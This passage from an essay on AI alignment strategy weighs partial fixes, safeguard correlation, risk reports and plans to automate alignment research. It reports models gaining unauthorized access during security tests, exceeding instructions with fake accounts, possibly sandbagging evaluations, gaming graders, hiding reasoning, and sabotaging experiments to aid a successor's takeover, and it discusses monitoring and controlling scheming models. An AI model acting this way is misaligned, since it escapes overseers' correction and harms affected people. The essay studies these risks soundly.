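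A case that defeats every safeguard sets a minimum failure rate for the whole set. If one case in a thousand defeats all ten safeguards, then all ten fail together at least 0.1% of the time, which is ten million times the estimate that assumes they fail independently. An adversary will look for such a case. A false picture in front of the ELK vault's camera could be one, because it would fool every safeguard that relies on what people can see.

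Different designers don't guarantee different mistakes either. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial shared failures. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable, which is a problem for any plan in which one AI checks another.

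A correlated safeguard can still be worth adding, since failing 3.7% of the time is better than failing 10%. To judge its value, developers need to know how often it catches what the other safeguards miss, and its own failure rate is a poor guide to that.

### What mathematicians do with counterexamples

A fix can handle a counterexample without adding much to anyone's understanding. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined how this happens in mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue between a teacher and pupils about one of Euler's formulas. For a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces seems always to equal 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the formula fails for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

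One pupil insists that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron, a response Lakatos calls *monster-barring*. Another restricts the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for these solids, but this *exception-barring* excludes many dented solids that also satisfy it, and doesn't explain why the formula fails for the hollow cube.

Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and look for the step that goes wrong. The proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, as if it were rubber. This fails for the hollow cube, because its inner surface isn't attached to its outer one. The pupils can therefore take the hidden assumption that the surface can be stretched flat and add it to the theorem as a condition. The theorem then covers the dented solids too. Lakatos calls this *lemma-incorporation*.

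Someone defending an alignment proposal can use any of the three responses. Suppose a reporter fails to mention the theft behind the false picture. Its developer could say that the reporter's job was only to describe the camera's view, restrict the reporter to questions people can check for themselves, or work out what the argument for the reporter had assumed. Prover-estimator debate is an example of the last response, since its theorem explicitly requires honest arguments to be stable.

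The other two responses are sometimes right. Christiano and colleagues excluded the case of a diamond whose atoms someone replaces over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about the correct answer. Restricting a method to checkable questions may be the right choice for a company this year, though it gives up on the problem the method was meant to solve. Stating a hidden assumption doesn't always help either, because the assumption can be so demanding that the theorem covers no case anyone cares about.

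Lakatos later applied a similar idea to whole lines of research. A *research programme* has a core that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is *progressive* if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if they only explain away known failures. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers in the 1840s kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. Astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but Vulcan didn't exist.

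By this standard, adversarial training for image classifiers looks progressive, because the classifiers kept much of their robustness under attacks that the method's inventors hadn't used. Many defences that hid the gradient look degenerating, because they withstood the attack that had broken an earlier defence but were broken by the next attack.

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected that the distinction sets no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. For example, William Prout suggested in 1815 that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him for a century, until physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37. Lakatos accepted that scientists may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest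 about its record.

The distinction is more useful for judging past research than for deciding what to do next, because it may take a long time to learn whether a partial result was progress. A company deciding whether to use a model next month can't wait a century to find out, as a mathematician can.

### Low risk, for how long?

Companies already make such decisions on partial evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misalignment into a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if it had gone unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

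The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

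There is no contradiction in agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting much of the argument for it. METR (2026) had drawn the same distinction in May, when it found that part of Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. The reason for believing that a risk is low also affects how long the belief will stay true. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, that a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards fail to stop it half the time. The risk is

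0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1%.

If a successor has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. A more capable model would probably also get past the safeguards more often, so 5% is likely too low.

In 2025, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. That reason may not hold for much longer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's accompanying estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October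 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier pace, a margin that would have lasted a year would last six months.

A company could therefore publish several reports in a row that correctly rate the risk as low, while its alignment methods make no progress.

### Four conditions for progress

These cases suggest four conditions that a partial fix should meet before anyone calls it progress:

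1. The remaining failure needs a further assumption, and someone has stated it.
2. People can check whether the assumption holds.
3. If the fix fails, someone will notice in time to act.
4. The fix removes failures instead of hiding them.

Stating the assumptions under which a proposal would fail gives critics something definite to attack. Everyone who reads METR's review, for example, knows that a large rise in capabilities would undermine its conclusion. But stating an assumption doesn't make it unlikely. The ELK contest gave prizes for proposals that forced the breaker to add an assumption to a counterexample, and nobody knew how probable the added assumptions were. An adversary can also make some assumptions come true. A counterexample may need the extra assumption that an AI will find the one remaining gap, but a capable AI that wants to find it probably will. And a vague proposal may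 seem robust only because nobody can say exactly how it would fail.

A company can check an assumption about a model's capability by testing whether the model can carry out the steps that sabotage requires, but the model might deliberately do badly on the tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists this kind of hidden ability among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. According to the report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

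The stronger objection is that requiring checks would penalize early theory. Most of the assumptions in the ELK contest concerned models that didn't exist, so a strict requirement would have given the entrants no credit. For research, it seems enough to say what observation would count against the assumption, even if nobody can make that observation yet. Deploying a model takes more than that, because the people relying on the model would have no warning if the assumption were false.

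The recent record on noticing failures is mixed. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AIs are still fairly bad at hiding what they do and have left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

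Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting material for METR. By then, the evidence had been in its own records for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

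Rein warns that records help only while the AI can't tamper with them, and wants companies to protect monitoring tools as carefully as other security-critical systems. Even perfect records wouldn't help with harm that nobody can reverse. But timely detection is too strict a condition for progress. A method that cuts undetectable failures from 10% to 1% is clearly an improvement.

The last condition exists because a fix can make failures harder to see, as happened in the training run where Google accidentally applied a penalty to a Gemini model's written reasoning. It is often hard to tell whether this has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos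 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement may have come from better training or from the newer models recognizing that they were being tested. METR (2026) similarly disagreed with Anthropic in March about how much models' awareness of tests weakened the company's alignment assessment.

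No partial fix could be proven to leave no hidden errors, because the proof would require something like a solution to ELK. Some hidden errors may also be tolerable. Suppose a fix reduces a model's errors from 100 a month, all visible, to 20 that nobody can see. This is a clear gain for restaurant recommendations, but it could be a loss for security software, because engineers would have found and repaired the 100 visible errors.

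A more practical requirement is to measure the failures in a way that the fix doesn't affect. In Google's accidental run, the model seemed to improve when judged by its written reasoning alone, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions showed that the penalty had backfired. If developers train the model to avoid those signs too, they will need another measure.

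## How should unsolved hard cases shape what researchers work on?

A researcher whose method handles nine of ten known failures could work on the tenth, make the method work better on today's models, or leave the tenth to someone better placed to deal with it, perhaps an AI. People who agree about what each method can do still disagree about which of these the researcher should do.

### Going straight at the hard cases

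Nate Soares argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong thing. He asks whether each of about a dozen research plans would still work after a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly begin to carry over to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who had more descendants, but people invented birth control once they were clever enough.

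Soares's test case is an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This ought to be one of the simplest goals to give an AI, since diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain lattice. But he thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would still be making diamond after a sharp left turn. A plan to make AIs truthful has to solve the same problem, and truth is much harder to define than diamond.

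He has a similar objection to ELK. Scientists might scan animals' brains throughout evolution and learn to decode vision, only for the scans to stop making sense when one species starts doing abstract mathematics. A reporter could lose track of a model just as abruptly. A reporter clever enough to keep up would have gone through a sharp left turn itself, and developers would need some reason to trust it.

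Several of these plans rely on AI improving gradually through training that developers control. Soares calls this assuming the problem away, but his own argument assumes a sharp left turn. He also warns that he is arguing with imaginary versions of real researchers and has probably misrepresented some of them.

His complaint is mainly about how the field divides its effort. He is glad that some people look for ways round the problem, and he doesn't need any single attempt to solve it to be likely to succeed. If a hundred research programmes each had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time. But he could find only a handful of serious attempts, and predicted "death by problem not assailed". In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he had said that his pessimism didn't come from thinking the problem extraordinarily difficult.

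In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth tries to explain the neglect. Suppose Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and switches to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their work matters. A third researcher, Carol, notices that tampering with sensors can make a failure undetectable, which breaks the usual cycle of testing and fixing. She can't see where to start, so she returns to an easier problem and justifies this afterwards, e.g. by saying that future AIs will handle the hard one.

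This story explains why easy work would be popular even if it were useless, so a topic's popularity is poor evidence of its value. The story doesn't show that the work is useless, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. One reader replied that much of what he criticizes is a sensible focus on problems people can make progress on.

The history of debate partly supports both sides. Over about six years, researchers in Bob's position turned the problem of obfuscated arguments into an explicit condition, that honest arguments be stable, and proved that a large class of better rules can't exist. That is more than a collection of small results. But none of it helps when an AI can't express its reasons in human concepts, which is close to the problem Carol gave up on.

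### Letting the next generation finish the job

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in *Alignment is not solved* that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. In his view, they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Because the model would work at a human level, people could read and check its work. AI was already writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

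Joe Carlsmith develops the argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely matches top human experts at all the thinking that alignment research involves. An aligned superintelligence could do this too, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence. People might manage to build an alignment MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided.

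The plan depends on people being able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds:

1. **Raising a number.** A researcher tries to improve a score, such as how rarely a model cheats.
2. **Normal science.** Judging the work takes interpretation and taste, but people can check it with experiments or mathematics.
3. **Conceptual research.** People can only think about it and argue, as in much of philosophy, and they often never agree.

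He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two. The resulting AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on debate, interpretability and other ways of checking AI, and people could use the improved methods to judge conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP won't itself require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

Carlsmith counts the early papers on amplification and debate as conceptual research. Inventing hard counterexamples and deciding which are plausible seems to be conceptual research too. If so, people who delegate this work to AIs would be handing over some of the work they are least able to check. The AI-generated mathematics of autumn 2026 doesn't remove this worry, because mathematicians can check a proof more strictly than researchers can check conceptual work.

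Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which include alignment research. He suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results and having the models replicate the most interesting ones. A reader objected that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Replication by those copies would catch results that were due to chance, but not shared errors of judgement.

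### If the hard case arrives first

A more serious objection is that the AI receiving the work may already be the hard case. Carlsmith discusses a claim he calls "if science then scheming", that any AI able to do serious science at the level of top humans would by default secretly seek power. The usual argument is that such research requires an AI that understands its own situation, makes plans and has long-term goals. He has three answers:

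1. **The AI might not scheme.** He thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and if progress is fast, the first automated researchers may be built in much the same way. A research field has long-term goals, but an AI that does one short task at a time needn't share them.
2. **Developers might detect or prevent scheming**, partly with help from less capable AIs.
3. **They might get useful work out of schemers.** They would have to restrict what the AIs could do and check all their work thoroughly. He says this should scare us, and that the first response should be to look for another plan. It would suit experiments better than conceptual research, and only until the results allowed developers to rule out scheming.

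The second answer needs the kind of test that earlier ELK methods failed to provide. The third depends on catching sabotage, and the sabotage could be very simple. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that flips the sign on some experimental results. Such a model could help design a successor that shares its goals and leave the successor to take over the world, rather than take over the world itself.

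The hard case might also arrive soon after the handover. Suppose automated researchers think 20 times as fast as people and become available six months before superintelligence. They would have ten years of thinking time, which is plenty for a problem that would take people five years but far too little for one that would take thirty. Their experiments also might not run any faster. Carlsmith says he has no fancy answer to this, and he wants developers to slow down even if the handover succeeds.

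Hubinger supports handing alignment research over to AI, but *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) gives four reasons why people should work on the hard parts now. Automation will be gradual, so researchers will probably still have a lot to do when the hard problems arrive. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of those problems first. People who haven't worked on them won't know what to ask the AI for, or how well it is doing. And a race between companies may leave no time to work on them later.

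### Where does an extra unit of progress help most?

Researchers could also put effort where it most raises the chance of success. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert agrees to advise a careless drone company despite putting the odds against its success at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but that raises the chance of success by only 0.0004 percentage points. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to about 47%.

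*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* applies this to research. Let x be the amount of alignment progress minus the difficulty of the problem. In the logistic model, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and a little extra progress raises it at the rate

dp/dx = p(1 − p).

| Chance of success | Value of a small unit of progress |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
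| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |

A unit of progress is worth about 25 times as much when the odds of success are even as when success is 1% or 99% likely.

Suppose an optimist gives a 90% probability to an easy world, where success is 99% likely, and 9% to a middling world, where it is 50% likely. Progress that helps only in the easy world is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.009. Progress that helps only in the middling world is worth 0.09 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.023, so the optimist should prepare for the middling world even though it is ten times less likely. The values are the same for a pessimist who gives 90% to a world where success is only 1% likely and 9% to the middling world. Both should therefore prepare for the middling world, which is worse than the optimist expects and better than the pessimist expects, and they could end up working on the same project.

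The factor of 25 depends partly on the shape of the curve, and would be about 15 if uncertainty about the difficulty followed a normal distribution. The effort required also matters, since a unit of progress may take much less work on a problem that few people have tried.

A bigger omission is that the model puts all progress on a single scale, which Soares disputes. Suppose success requires both a fix for today's failures, which has a 50% chance, and a method that survives a sharp left turn, which has a 1% chance. If the two are independent, the overall chance is 0.5%. Raising the first chance to 90% brings the overall chance to 0.9%, while raising the second to 10% instead brings it to 5%, even though both improvements multiply the odds by a similar factor. If every part is necessary, researchers should usually work on the weakest one, and following the advice to look for even odds can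 lead them to work on the wrong part.

Pessimists can also abuse the model. In the drone dialogue, an investor proposes assuming the bad news is false because she can't win if it is true. The expert replies that someone might do this once in a lifetime, but that such assumptions accumulate quickly. Five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, have about a 0.2% chance of all being true. A researcher who keeps adding hopeful assumptions may end up with a plan that depends on all of them when they are almost certainly not all true.

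### Have researchers met the hard cases yet?

Hubinger thinks the models of late 2025 were mostly well aligned, but he remains worried because researchers had met only the easy versions of the main problems. People could still read what a model had done and judge it. The misaligned models researchers had found were easy to catch because they often wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning.

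He counts some of the evidence as good news. In early 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that training a model to predict text would alone lead to catastrophic misalignment, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. But he gave a higher chance, 20–25%, to a different danger that could arise if companies train models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for example by running a business, because such training rewards gathering resources and influence. He thought companies had done too little of this training for anyone to know what would happen.

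Adrià Garriga-Alonso draws a much more hopeful conclusion in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). In one experiment, an AI trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers, but almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. Some people argue that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide their thoughts, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover. This is good evidence about those models, but weaker evidence about models that can hide their thoughts. The accidental penalty in Google's training run showed how easily a developer can teach a model to leave things out.

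Other researchers have become more hopeful too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, who proposed mathematical guarantees for AI, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Yet Leike, who is also hopeful, says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". Even Garriga-Alonso still sees some alignment risk from future models and wants to forecast what they will be like, according to *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, a page for prospective research trainees.

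He hopes that each generation of models will help to align the next. The main question in *Will we get alignment by default*, his debate with Simon Lermen, is whether developers will get repeated attempts or only one. Hubinger replied to him that AI improves exponentially, so the gap between a model and its successor keeps growing. Another participant in that discussion objected that whether the gap grows depends on how it is measured. If successive models can handle tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, the gap in hours doubles each time, but each model still handles tasks exactly twice as long as the previous model could.

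Whether the weaker model can check the stronger one matters more than the units. If the weaker model can split an eight-hour task into two four-hour pieces and check each, a steady doubling in task length isn't much of a problem. Hubinger doubts that every task can be split this way, especially the task of overseeing something smarter than yourself. Christiano raised the same objection to amplification.

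### What should interpretability aim for?

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have had a similar argument. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had turned to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and asked others to follow. It measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real goal and which researchers can test now. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

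Nanda had already lowered his aims by July 2025, when he argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps. If the gaps fell at random, such a tool would catch about 81% of a model's concepts on average. A misaligned model might keep its plans in the other 19%, though nobody knows whether it could do so deliberately. Hubinger points out that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at not thinking about the test.

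A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends ambitious research by arguing that nobody could have described in advance how the most important breakthroughs would be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them. This is true of Newton and Darwin, but we remember them because they succeeded, and the argument gives a funder no way to recognize the next such breakthrough. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a measurable task, the research that survives will be whatever beat them, even if it taught nobody how the model works.

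This is Wentworth's worry about Bob again, but the pragmatic approach partly addresses it, because a proxy task can expose a method that only seems to explain something. Researchers still have to choose tasks that resemble the hard cases, without any hard cases to compare them with.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Three questions are factual: whether hard cases will appear suddenly, whether milder failures will come first as warnings, and whether the first AIs able to do alignment research will be schemers. Good behaviour in today's models is evidence on all three, but how strong that evidence is depends on what each side expected to see.

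Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether alignment is easy or hard, and is certain that models would behave well if it is easy. If good behavior is also 80% likely when alignment is hard, seeing it lowers the chance that alignment is hard only from 50% to 44%. If it is just 20% likely, the chance falls to 17%. Garriga-Alonso argues that the pessimists expected ruthless optimizers by now and should admit they were wrong. Soares wrote in 2022 that his view did not predict much more advance evidence than people already had. Today's good news is therefore only weak evidence against his view, but he also can't offer doubters much of a test before the sharp left turn.

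Hubinger and Leike disagree mostly about strategy. Both think that current models are fairly well aligned, that nobody has solved alignment for superhuman models, and that AI should do much of the research. Leike prioritizes reaching a trustworthy automated researcher more than Hubinger does, and Hubinger gives more priority to preparing the hard problems for it. More evidence about today's models wouldn't show which strategy is better, and a large organization can pursue both.

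People also partly choose how hard they try. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in Transformer, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". In the logistic model, this would put us on the steep part of the curve, where most kinds of extra work are worth doing.

In 2021, Paul Christiano gave theoretical work up to a 50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. He now sounds more urgent. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Models can do this without alien concepts, and the tests on versions of o3 found an early form of it.

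If he is right about the timing, research that would take people ten years is worth much less unless AI can speed it up. That strengthens the case for handing the work to AI soon. But if models are learning to produce whatever their graders approve of, they may also produce alignment research that reviewers approve of, whether or not it is right.
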